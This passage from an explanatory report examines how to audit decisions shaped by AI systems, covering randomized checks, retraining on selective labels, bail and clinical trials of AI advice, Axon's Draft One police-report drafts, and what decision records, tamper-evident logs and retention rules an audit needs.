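Under the US Department of Labor's Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme, states already draw random samples of unemployment claims, and investigators check whether the decisions were right. The samples include both paid and denied claims, so the checks can find overpayments as well as wrongful refusals. The programme measures the accuracy of a state's decisions as a whole, so to audit software with these samples, the state would also need a record of which decisions the software had influenced.

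### When is a random check acceptable?

Rereading a randomly chosen file is easy to justify. It takes staff time and exposes private information to one more person, but it does not make the decision worse for the person concerned. If the reviewer finds a wrongful refusal, the agency can reverse it.

A medical test is harder to justify because it may hurt the patient. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that giving every patient the best available test may not be clinically or ethically appropriate. It describes a study of scans for blood clots in the lungs in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the invasive test that would show whether they had a clot. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. Waiting for signs spares patients a risky procedure but can miss clots that never cause symptoms, so it may make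 the scan look more accurate than it is.

The most contested checks require changing the decision itself, by hiring rejected applicants or releasing defendants whom a judge would have jailed. The person chosen usually benefits, but a released defendant may hurt somebody, and a randomly hired applicant may take the place of a better one. Nobody needs to jail people at random to gather evidence, because the behaviour of released defendants is already visible.

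The main objection to releasing people by lottery is that a defendant is entitled to a decision based on his own case, and so is the person he might harm. A judge who jails one man and releases another just like him because of a lottery can't give either man a reason for the difference. But chance already plays a large part. In New York, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest judges means that for at least 22 in every 100 defendants, release depended on which group of judges heard the case. A lottery would make this chance visible and produce evidence that could reduce needless detention later.

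An institution can reduce the risk by limiting the lottery to borderline cases, where experts disagree and a mistake in either direction does less harm. It can also offer something smaller than the full benefit, as the company in Cowgill's experiment did when it guaranteed interviews rather than jobs. But a lottery among borderline defendants provides no evidence about those whom every judge considers dangerous, and an interview is only a rough guide to job performance.

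### How retraining can lock in a mistake

Unseen outcomes also affect the next version of an AI system if its developers train it on the results of the previous version. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that one round of retraining on accepted cases can move a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow. Performative prediction is the study of models whose use changes the people or outcomes they predict, but the result holds even if the model changes nobody's behaviour.

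Their example can be restated in terms of lending. Nine in ten applicants belong to group A and the rest to group B, and all of them would repay. The model has one setting, which cannot be negative. Raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for group B and lowers it for group A by the same amount. At zero, the model gives both groups a 50% chance, which is just enough for a loan. With complete data, retraining would set it to zero, the best available value.

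Suppose the setting starts slightly above zero, so that the model gives group A a 48% chance of repaying and group B a 52% chance. The lender approves only group B, and all of these borrowers repay, so the lender's records show no defaults. Because the records contain only repaid loans to group B, retraining the model on them raises the setting to its maximum. If that maximum gives group B a 95% chance, group A's predicted chance falls to 5%, although everyone in group A would have repaid.

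Real models have many more settings, and retraining won't always go this badly. But the example shows that good results among accepted people are no evidence that the rejections were right. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), by the same researchers, makes a similar point about fairness. One common test compares qualified people's chances of acceptance across groups. If an auditor applies it only to accepted people, the acceptance rate is 100% in every group, so the system always passes.

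Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require accepting more applicants. For each rejected applicant, the developers set a lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment, and the model learns to do well even in a bad case within that range. This guarantees that the model stays within a limited distance of the one that complete data would produce. The distance shrinks as the ranges narrow and the lender rejects fewer people. In a lending simulation, the method came close to retraining with every outcome known. The guarantee no longer holds if the true chance of repayment lies outside the range.

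The lender could also approve some group A applicants at random. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, it lends to all 100 in group B and 45 of the 900 in group A, and all 145 repay. If the developers simply add the 45 loans to the training data, group A is still so under-represented that the model predicts only a 31% chance of repayment for its applicants and keeps rejecting them. If the developers count each of the 45 loans 20 times, because each borrower had a one in 20 chance of selection, the setting returns to zero and both groups qualify.

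## How can an audit tell what the AI's advice changed?

To find out what the AI's advice changed, an auditor has to compare the same decision made with and without it. A random check may establish that a radiologist using AI missed a tumour, but not that the AI caused the mistake. She might have missed the tumour anyway, or ignored a correct warning from the AI.

### Repaired and spoiled decisions

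The simplest comparison is between people's judgements before and after they see the AI's advice. Suppose doctors record a first judgement in 1,000 cases and are wrong in 115. After seeing the advice, they correct 40 of these mistakes but also abandon 25 judgements that were right.

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement right | 860 | 25 (spoiled) | 885 |
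| First judgement wrong | 40 (repaired) | 75 | 115 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

An auditor who examines only the 100 wrong final decisions will find the 25 that the AI's advice spoiled but none of the 40 it repaired. She might then recommend withdrawing the AI, which would raise the number of mistakes from 100 to 115. If she looks only at the totals, she will see 15 fewer mistakes but miss the 25 patients whom the doctors would have judged correctly on their own.

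To fill in the table, an auditor needs to know the first judgement, the final decision and the truth in each case. If nobody recorded the first judgement, the auditor can't tell the 25 decisions that went from right to wrong from the 75 that were wrong from the start. The auditor also needs the AI's output to tell whether a doctor who changed her mind was following its advice.

Even where the truth is unknown, an auditor can measure how strongly advice moves people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice, used for numerical answers, is how far people move toward the AI's number, as a fraction of the original gap. If a judge first puts a risk at 20%, the AI estimates 60% and the judge settles on 30%, the weight is 0.25. Neither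 measure shows whether the change was an improvement. To calculate the net effect, the auditor needs the truth only for cases in which people changed their answers, because the other answers are the same before and after the advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) collected all four facts in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They gave each of 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians chose an answer, saw the AI's answer with the passages it cited, and could then change their own. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

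| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 44 |

Only 17 of the 128 wrong final answers came from physicians who gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong one. In another 61, physicians saw the right answer but didn't adopt it. The AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better by always accepting its answer. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that similarly found physicians and AI together did no better than the AI alone.

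The six physicians' decisions in the first row are odd, because the AI had agreed with a right answer and the physician changed it anyway. People sometimes change their minds because they look at a question twice. Some of the 110 repairs may also have come from a second look, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the AI's effect from that of reconsideration.

### Giving the advice at random

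Random assignment removes this problem. If a lottery decides which cases come with advice, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and any difference in mistakes beyond chance is due to the advice. Michigan's agency did not assign fraud cases to its staff at random, so the lower reversal rate for staff-handled findings can't show how many mistakes the staff prevented.

Ben-Michael and colleagues, a group that includes the statistician Kosuke Imai, developed a framework for comparing three ways of deciding: a human alone, a human with AI, and AI alone. It scores each by its mistakes:

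risk = share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives

In the bail example, a false negative occurs when someone released without cash bail commits a new crime. A false positive means requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime if released without it. The weight ℓ is how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. If ℓ is 1, the risk is the error rate.

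They applied the framework to the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, whose data were also used to compare the judge with the Public Safety Assessment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. A court employee numbered the cases as they arrived. In even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the facts behind them, and the judge decided the odd-numbered cases without it. Prosecutors could not influence the numbering. The analysis covers 1,891 people from the trial's first year, each followed for 12 months.

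| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| No cash bail, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| No cash bail, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The second row contains the false negatives, and their share fell by about one percentage point. The last row includes the false positives, but they can't be identified. This is the selective labels problem again, and providing the advice at random solves part of it.

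An auditor can learn how much the score changed the share of defendants who faced cash bail needlessly without knowing the share itself. The percentage of all defendants who would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail is unknown, but it should be the same in cases with and without the score, because the case number decided which cases got one. Suppose it is 60%. Without the score, the judge released 52.4% of all defendants without cash bail and saw them stay out of trouble, so another 7.6% must have faced cash bail needlessly. With the score, the first figure was 53.1%, which leaves 6.9%. If the unknown percentage is 75%, the shares who faced cash bail needlessly are 22.6% and 21.9%. The difference is 0.7 points in both cases.

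When ℓ is 1, the two changes add up to just under two fewer mistakes per 100 hearings. But the margin of error is about seven in either direction, by a simple calculation from these counts, so the score may have prevented a fair number of mistakes or caused some. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant difference, using slightly updated data and adjusting for defendants' characteristics.

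One reason may be that the score changed few decisions. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of cases where the judge didn't, so the score raised agreement by only 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. An auditor who had only the cases where the judge saw the recommendation might wrongly conclude that the judge usually followed the tool.

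Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, because the trial had no group in which the score decided. For new crimes, the data show that the judge did better if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing somebody who reoffends. At lower ratios the result was unclear, and the score did not clearly do better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it made more needless demands for bail than the judge, though this is little evidence of how newer models would do.

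The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If a defendant behaves differently because she learns that her score is high, the comparison is no longer valid. This could have happened, since *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that lawyers on both sides also saw the printout. The method also assumes that seeing scores in some cases does not change how the judge decides the others. A judge who learns from the printouts what to look for may start to apply the same criteria without them, which would make the score's effect look smaller than it is.

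The 1,891 cases were about 40% of those enrolled. Danser and colleagues report on the whole trial, which ran until the end of 2019. New crimes followed 28% of the cases in which the judge saw the score and 27% of the others, a difference that chance can easily explain. The score did change decisions, though. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not.

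The researchers' best guess is that the score predicted defendants' behaviour poorly in Dane County and that bail itself did little to change it. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even excellent advice could hardly have reduced crime, though it could still have spared people needless bail. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the wider research and conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

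The county ended the randomization before it had these results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 3, 2020, staff would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody. With no comparison group after that date, nobody can repeat the analysis for later years.

### When the advice is wrong

A trial like this measures the average effect of advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Researchers can plant errors in the advice to see what effect wrong advice has. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI and checking its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT.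 For half of them, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

Physicians who were offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who were offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. This gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in those three was about 28 points.

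However, no group worked without AI. The physicians with flawed advice may have done worse than they would have done alone, or they may merely have missed the help that the others received. Only the first would count as spoiling. An older experiment with 27 radiologists, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, also had no group without AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI suggested the right category and 45.5% when it suggested a wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

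These experiments contain far more wrong advice than a good system would give. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. In 32 readings, pathologists were less accurate after using the AI, and only 12 of these met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. The number of decisions that wrong advice makes worse depends on how often people get it and how readily they follow it, so an auditor can't apply the rate of harm from an experiment with planted errors to a working hospital.

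What appears alongside the advice also matters. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had first answered correctly gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a cited passage supported the AI's wrong answer. When they thought no passage did, they gave it up in 2 of 25. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so physicians may have seen support in the passages because they already doubted themselves. But an auditor who stored the AI's answers without the passages could not have noticed the pattern.

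### Does asking for a first judgement change it?

Hospitals and courts may object that recording a first judgement takes time and alters the decisions the auditor wants to study. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, provides some evidence on both points. The researchers randomly assigned 70 American clinicians to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Those who gave their own first took 688 seconds per case and the others took 631, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

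Overall scores were similar in the two groups, but the clinicians who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Committing to an answer may have made those who answered first less willing to drop it. The AI also behaved differently when clinicians went first. They pasted their answers into the system, and in a sample of 29 of these cases, the AI's own list contained all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital can prevent this by hiding the clinician's first judgement from the AI until it has answered.

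Changes in the doctor's behavior are harder to prevent. She may think harder than usual because she knows someone will check her first answer, and the advice will appear to add little. Or she may put in less effort because she expects help, and the advice will appear to fix mistakes she would not normally have made.

An auditor needs first judgements for only a random sample of cases. Suppose a hospital handles 20,000 cases a year and asks for a first judgement in 2,000 of them. At 92 extra seconds each, this takes about 51 hours a year, compared with 511 for all cases. With the rates in the invented example, the sample would contain about 80 repaired and 50 spoiled decisions. The estimated share of spoiled decisions would be 2.5%, plus or minus 0.7 percentage points.

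Sampling reduces the work involved, but doctors may still behave differently in the sampled cases. To measure this, the hospital can divide a random sample into three groups. In the first, doctors get no advice. In the second, they get it immediately, as usual. In the third, they record a judgement before seeing it. Comparing the first two groups gives the net effect of the advice in normal use. Comparing the last two shows whether asking for a first judgement changed the final decisions. If withholding good advice could harm patients, the first group should be small or limited to less serious cases.

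The hospital needs the third group to learn how the advice helps, because the first two show only whether it does. In the invented example, the first two groups would have error rates of 11.5% without advice and 10% with it. Those rates would be the same whether the advice repaired 15 decisions and spoiled none or repaired 40 and spoiled 25. The hospital would also need about 6,700 cases in each of these groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in error rates, compared with about 2,300 cases that have both a first and a final judgement.

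### Summaries, rankings and agents

A first judgement is useful only if the AI has not already shaped it. Suppose an AI condenses a patient's 300-page file into two pages and recommends nothing. If the summary leaves out an allergy, the doctor's first judgement will be wrong for the same reason as her final one, and a before-and-after table will show no effect. Rankings can cause the same problem. A recruiter who has time to read only 40 of 200 applications starts at the top of the AI's list and never forms an opinion of the applicant ranked 150th.

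Sometimes there is no chance to ask people for their own judgment before the AI gives advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information and forming their first ideas.

In all these cases an auditor can randomly vary what people see. Doctors get the summary for some cases and only the full file for others. Recruiters get the applications in random order for some vacancies. The auditor then compares the decisions with the truth, as in the bail trial.

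*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports such a comparison for an AI tool used before patients saw a specialist. The researchers tested whether they could tell from the specialists' notes which consultations had involved the tool, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in five areas, including diagnosis, test ordering and treatment plans. This is good evidence that the specialists did not copy the AI's assessments wholesale, but weaker evidence that the tool changed no decisions, because a few changes in different directions would leave the notes much the same on average. The comparison also didn't test which decisions were right.

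NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, plans a similar trial of AI-drafted notes, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. It will turn the tool on for some clinicians and not for others, and compare the quality of their notes and the time they take. AI-drafted notes also make auditing harder because they become part of the file. If a draft omits a symptom and the clinician doesn't notice, a blinded reviewer who later reads the file will miss the symptom too, and may approve a wrong decision.

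AI agents carry out whole tasks themselves, so there may be no human judgement involved. Suppose an agent requests documents for a benefit claim, decides the claim and sends the letter, and an official approves 200 such decisions with one click. Checking a random sample can still show how many were wrong. To learn whether officials would have done better, the agency has to give some randomly chosen claims to officials who work without the agent. They must start from the original claim and request their own documents, because the agent's file contains only what the agent requested.

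The agency also has to choose the right comparison. If the agent replaced fixed rules like Michigan's, comparing its decisions with those of careful officials would show how good the agent is, but not whether introducing it helped or harmed claimants. To find that out, the agency would have to run the old rules on the same claims.

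## What must be recorded when a decision is made?

An auditor can't measure what an AI's advice changed without knowing what the advice was. Nobody can find this out for thousands of American police reports.

Axon sells Draft One, a program that uses a variant of ChatGPT to draft police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. The officer should correct the draft, add what the microphone missed, sign a statement that the report is accurate and paste the text into the department's files. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the draft disappeared as soon as the officer closed the window. Neither Axon nor the police kept a copy, so there was no record of which words the program had written.

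Suppose such a report says that a man "made a threatening gesture", one of EFF's examples. The program processes only sound, so either it guessed or the officer added the phrase. The video may show that the man made no such gesture, but the department still wouldn't know whether to discipline the officer or to look for similar errors in every other report the program drafted.

Reading a police report more closely doesn't reveal whether AI helped draft it. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) describes an experiment by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, in which 92 police supervisors assessed 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate on average, but did no better than chance at identifying them.

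At a roundtable, an Axon product manager said the company didn't store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025) quotes a statement in which Axon argued that police have long kept only the final, approved report, and that the officer remains responsible for all of it. Axon also pointed to an unalterable audit trail that shows when officers use Draft One. According to EFF, however, that trail showed little more than that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. EFF also rejects the comparison with ordinary editing, because an officer who revises his own text is the only author, whereas here the program writes one version and the officer another.

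Later that year, California sided with EFF by passing SB 524. The law, in force since January 2026 as *Penal Code section 13663*, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio footage, if any, went into the report. An earlier version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft (California Legislature, 2025). The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* assigns the final law's duties to its deputies. When the governor signed the bill, EFF noted that departments would have to get Axon to change its product, save the drafts themselves, or stop using the product.

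Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a new setting, announced for December 2025, that stores the original draft. Only American agencies can use it, and it is off until an agency turns it on.

Even with the setting on, some of the evidence isn't kept. Before the program writes anything, an officer can type or dictate extra details for it to include. The system logs that the officer did this but doesn't store the details. If the stored draft includes a threatening gesture, an auditor can't tell whether the program invented it or the officer supplied it. California law requires the audit trail to identify the footage but doesn't mention these added details.

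### A minimum decision record

A better approach is to start from the questions an audit has to answer and work back to what somebody must store. The audits described so far suggest this minimum:

| What to store | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| The raw evidence, not only a summary | Did the AI or the human overlook something that was available at the time? |
| The system's exact version, instructions and settings | Which other decisions may have the same fault? |
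| The output as the human saw it | Was the advice wrong, or did the human ignore good advice? |
| The human's judgement before and after the advice | Did the advice repair a mistake, cause one or change nothing? |
| The reasons for the decision | If the decision was wrong, was it still reasonable? |
| The chance that the case would be selected for checking | How many unchecked decisions does this case stand for? |
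| An identifier that links the case to later outcomes | Did the decision turn out to be right? |

Raw evidence can also answer questions that nobody thought of in advance, so keeping it is the best protection against having guessed wrong about what to log. In Heber City, Utah, an AI draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. According to SmarterArticles, the recording revealed the cause, which was the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging by AI systems, warns that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is in use.

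The record needs more than a product's name to identify the system. Axon is building a way for Draft One to learn each agency's style rules over time. Two departments could then use the same product on the same day with different instructions, and one department's instructions could change between January and June.

The output a human sees can differ from what the model produced. Some agencies have Draft One insert absurd sentences, for example about a spy network of trained squirrels, to make sure officers read the text. The program adds these after saving the original draft, so the saved version isn't the one the officer edited. This difference matters little for an audit, because officers must remove the inserted sentences before they can submit a report. On a doctor's screen, though, a colour or the order of a list might affect the decision, and an auditor who has only the model's raw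 answer can't check whether it did.

People don't always give their real reasons, but reasons written down before the outcome is known are free of hindsight. They also help correct for selective testing, as with the untested heart patients.

The organisation also has to keep these records for decisions where nothing unusual happened. The events that trigger a log entry in the draft standard include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. Logging the requests and outcomes would cover confident mistakes about ordinary cases, which a system that logged only the other three would miss.

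### One patient's record

In this invented example, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and a doctor who has access to an AI system sends her home.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Case 48213. A separate, locked list connects case numbers to patients, so that staff can add later test results, admissions and deaths |
| Raw evidence | ECG from 13:06, blood test from 13:15, the nurse's notes, and the full three-page letter from the patient's own doctor |
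| System | Chest-pain adviser, version 4.2.1, with instruction text no. 17. "Low risk" means below 2%. The system can search hospital records but not the internet |
| First judgement, 14:28 | Keep her for a second blood test. Chance of a heart attack: 5% |
| Output shown, 14:31 | "Low risk (1.4%). Discharge is reasonable", above a five-line summary of the letter. Stored as an image of the screen |
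| Final decision, 14:35 | Discharge. Chance of a heart attack: 1% |
| Reasons | ECG unchanged since last year, pain has eased, low score |
| Chance of checking | 1 in 50. The hospital asks for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases. After discharge, it calls back a random fifth of those patients for a blood test |
| Result, added the next day | The blood test shows damage to the heart muscle |

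The first judgement, to keep her, would have been right, so the advice made the decision worse. The auditor then reads the full letter and finds that the woman had been getting chest pain on the stairs for two weeks, which the AI's summary left out. The doctor may have acted reasonably if she read only the summary. The hospital can use the version and instruction numbers to find other patients' letters that the system summarised in the same way, and have them reread.

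Because this patient had a 1 in 50 chance of selection, the auditor counts her as 50 discharges when estimating the error rate. The auditor could learn just as much about what went wrong from a patient who returned on her own with a heart attack, but couldn't add her case to that estimate.

### Why running the system again may not help

A hospital that stored only the evidence could recover the advice by running the system again if the system used fixed rules. Michigan's fraud system, for example, would flag the same claim every time it was given the same wage data.

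A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can summarize the same letter well one day and badly the next. Setting the randomness to zero reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it, because rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely words is selected. These differences depend on the hardware and on how the computer groups requests. EFF raised this problem about Draft One because, if an officer generated several drafts from one recording, nobody could check afterwards whether the program had interpreted the sound differently each time.

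The model may also be gone. AI companies retire old versions, and a hospital that rents access over the internet can't run a model its supplier has withdrawn. Agents are even harder to rerun because they look things up, and a web page or a benefits office's address register may have changed since the agent read it. Storing every page the agent read solves only part of this, because the agent may search for something else on a second run.

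Repeated runs can still show how common a fault is. If the hospital has the old model summarise the woman's letter 100 times and 30 of the summaries omit the pain on the stairs, the omission is a common fault. A single rerun would have had a 70% chance of including the symptom, and the supplier could have presented that result as proof that the system worked. Even if all 100 summaries included the symptom, the hospital could conclude only that the omission probably happens less than 3% of the time, which could still mean hundreds of omissions a year among 20,000 such patients. The hospital can know what the doctor read at 14:31 only if somebody stored that summary.

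An organisation that runs a model on its own computers can help auditors by keeping a copy of the model and the software around it. Auditors can then test how changing the inputs affects the result, such as whether the score changes if the patient is a man.

### How to detect a changed record

A hospital that expects a lawsuit has a reason to improve its records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that organisations keep a chronological, tamper-evident ledger of what happens to a system, from its selection to any incidents. Tamper-evident means that people can still change an entry, but not without leaving a trace. One common method works like this:

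1. When the doctor makes the final decision, a computer calculates a fingerprint of the record, which is a short string of characters. Changing even a comma in the record produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly write a second record with the same one.
2. The computer puts this fingerprint in a log. Each log entry also contains a fingerprint of the whole entry before it.
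3. Suppose somebody later changes the woman's score from 1.4% to 4.1%. Her record no longer matches its fingerprint in the log. If he corrects that log entry, it no longer matches the next one, and so on to the end.
4. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate every later entry. To prevent this, the hospital sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a regulator, every night. A rewritten log would not match the fingerprints the regulator already holds.

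The regulator learns nothing about the patients. The hospital can also delete a record without breaking the chain, because the fingerprint stays in place. Somebody could guess a short record by trying likely contents until the fingerprint matched, so the computer must add a long random number to each record before calculating the fingerprint. The hospital deletes that number with the record.

None of this shows that a record was true or complete when it was made. Draft One's audit trail may well be unalterable, as Axon says, but a log of who requested a draft doesn't show what the draft contained. To detect decisions that nobody entered, an auditor has to compare the number of log entries with a separate count, such as the number of patients discharged.

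### How long should the record last?

Errors can take weeks or years to come to light. The drug company's lawyer pointed out the mistakes in the CorMedix ruling about three weeks after the judge issued it. Doctors find interval cancers up to two years after the scan, and some of Michigan's fraud findings were nearly four years old when the agency finished its review. People exonerated in 2024 had lost an average of 13.5 years in prison.

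A short retention period can seem long enough because deleting records prevents auditors from proving errors later. Suppose that, with complete records, auditors could eventually prove 100 decisions wrong, 70 of them within four years and 30 after that. If the organisation deletes everything after four years, nobody can prove the last 30. Every proven error will have come to light within four years, so a manager could conclude that four years is enough.

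The missing 30 may also be the most serious, because a man serving a life sentence has a reason to keep asking for decades, while somebody with a small fine gives up or forgets. Better tests can also become available over time, as they did for Larry Youngblood.

It therefore makes sense to keep a record for at least as long as the decision affects the person, plus the time needed to challenge it. California comes close by requiring agencies to keep the AI draft for as long as the official report. Axon's software, by contrast, has an option that deletes a stored draft once the agency has deleted the footage behind it. In its guide, the company warns agencies against this option if they must keep reports longer than footage.

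It may be enough to keep a rejected job applicant's records for a few years, unless the same software continues to reject her elsewhere. The next section covers the retention periods that laws require.

### Privacy, cost and the fear of lawsuits

Keeping records for a long time has disadvantages. The discharged woman's record contains her medical history, and a million such records would be valuable to thieves and tempting to curious employees. Deleting the records is the surest protection against both.

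Cost is a weaker objection for most decisions. According to ISO/IEC's draft, logging adds complexity and expense and can slow a system down. But 20,000 patient records of one megabyte each would take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Video takes far more space, though police often store it anyway. Staff time probably costs more than storage, which is why the hospital asks for first judgements in only a tenth of cases.

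One way to protect privacy is sealed storage. The hospital encrypts old records and gives the key to an outside body, which releases it only for an audit or a court order. Axon's records system uses a simpler version, which hides the original drafts but keeps them when police seal an incident. But if an agency blacks out part of a narrative while partly sealing an incident, the system deletes the whole original draft unless somebody has downloaded it. In Axon's evidence system, by contrast, agencies can't delete stored drafts that have no footage attached, however private they are.

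Another option is to keep full records only for a random sample of decisions. This works well for estimating an error rate, but it doesn't help a person whose case is outside the sample. A prisoner who says that software invented a line in his police report needs the draft of that report, and the department's error rate is no substitute, even if it is accurate. Sampling is therefore better suited to decisions with small consequences.

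Organisations can also delete records in stages. A hospital might keep everything for three years, then seal the records and remove names and addresses, and after 15 years delete all but a random sample. It is better to keep a coded identifier under seal until the outcomes have arrived, because if the hospital removed it earlier to protect privacy, nobody could connect the decision to a later heart attack. The fingerprints in the log can help show that the hospital deleted records on schedule and not because they had become embarrassing.

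The fear of lawsuits is harder to answer because it is realistic. A record showing that a doctor was right at 14:28 and changed her mind at 14:35 would help the patient's lawyer. Mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed more harshly when an AI had found it.

But the same record could protect her if it showed that the summary she relied on was misleading. A stored draft could clear an officer accused of inventing a gesture, or stop him from blaming the program for one he did invent. A law can also limit how lawyers use a record. Under California's law, an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement, which should make it harder to present the program's mistake as something the officer once said.

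When record-keeping is voluntary, careless organisations have an advantage because careful ones create evidence against themselves. Requiring everyone to keep records removes that advantage. Another reason to require records is that some of these lawsuits should succeed. In the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association argues that accused people, like judges and juries, deserve to know who wrote the police report. An agency that avoids keeping records to save itself trouble also makes it harder for people to prove that it harmed them.

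### Asking for one case

An organisation can have an excellent records policy and still be unable to find a particular record. When EFF requested public records, police in Lafayette, Indiana, replied that they couldn't list the reports officers had drafted with Axon's Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, because its reports carried a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon has since added a report that shows agencies how their officers use the program.

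Kostakis Bouzoukas, who manages technology governance, proposes making such tests routine in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*. In a proof drill, an organisation must reconstruct one recent AI-influenced case from its records, clearly enough for an outsider to follow from beginning to end. Regulators could ask for one during an ordinary inspection or after a complaint. Bouzoukas suggests a 72-hour deadline as a starting point for some kinds of work.

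The file must show what went into the system, what came out, what people did with the output and when. It must also record the version, instructions and settings in force, where the important inputs came from, who was responsible, and what the organisation changed afterwards. A failed drill shows a gap that somebody has to fix before the next drill, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing.

These requirements overlap heavily with the minimum record, but they don't include a judgement made before seeing the AI's advice or the probability that a case would be selected for checking. An organisation could therefore pass every drill without knowing whether its AI prevents more mistakes than it causes. Bouzoukas would also limit drills to cases in which a consequential step went differently than it would have without the AI's output, but often nobody can tell which cases those are. It would be simpler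 to include every case in which the AI decided or a human saw its output.

The regulator should choose the case at random, because an organisation that picks its own will pick a well-documented one. One drill is also weak evidence. If a tenth of an organisation's records are incomplete, a single randomly chosen record has a 90% chance of being complete, while a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one incomplete record. A few of the 20 should be old. Asking the hospital for the record of a discharge from nine years ago tests whether it kept the file and can still open it.

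## What do laws require, and who gets to see the records?

A hospital is most likely to have the record of a discharge from nine years ago if a law required it to keep one. Starting in December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs, but these need to include much less than the minimum record described above. American rules vary by state and industry. In both the EU and the US, an organisation may have to keep records that the people affected can't easily obtain.

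### The EU's AI Act

The Act's record-keeping duties cover "high-risk" systems. Some of these stand alone, such as software for hiring, policing, courts or public benefits. Others are built into products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, from its deployer, which uses it. If a hospital buys a chest-pain adviser from a software company, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

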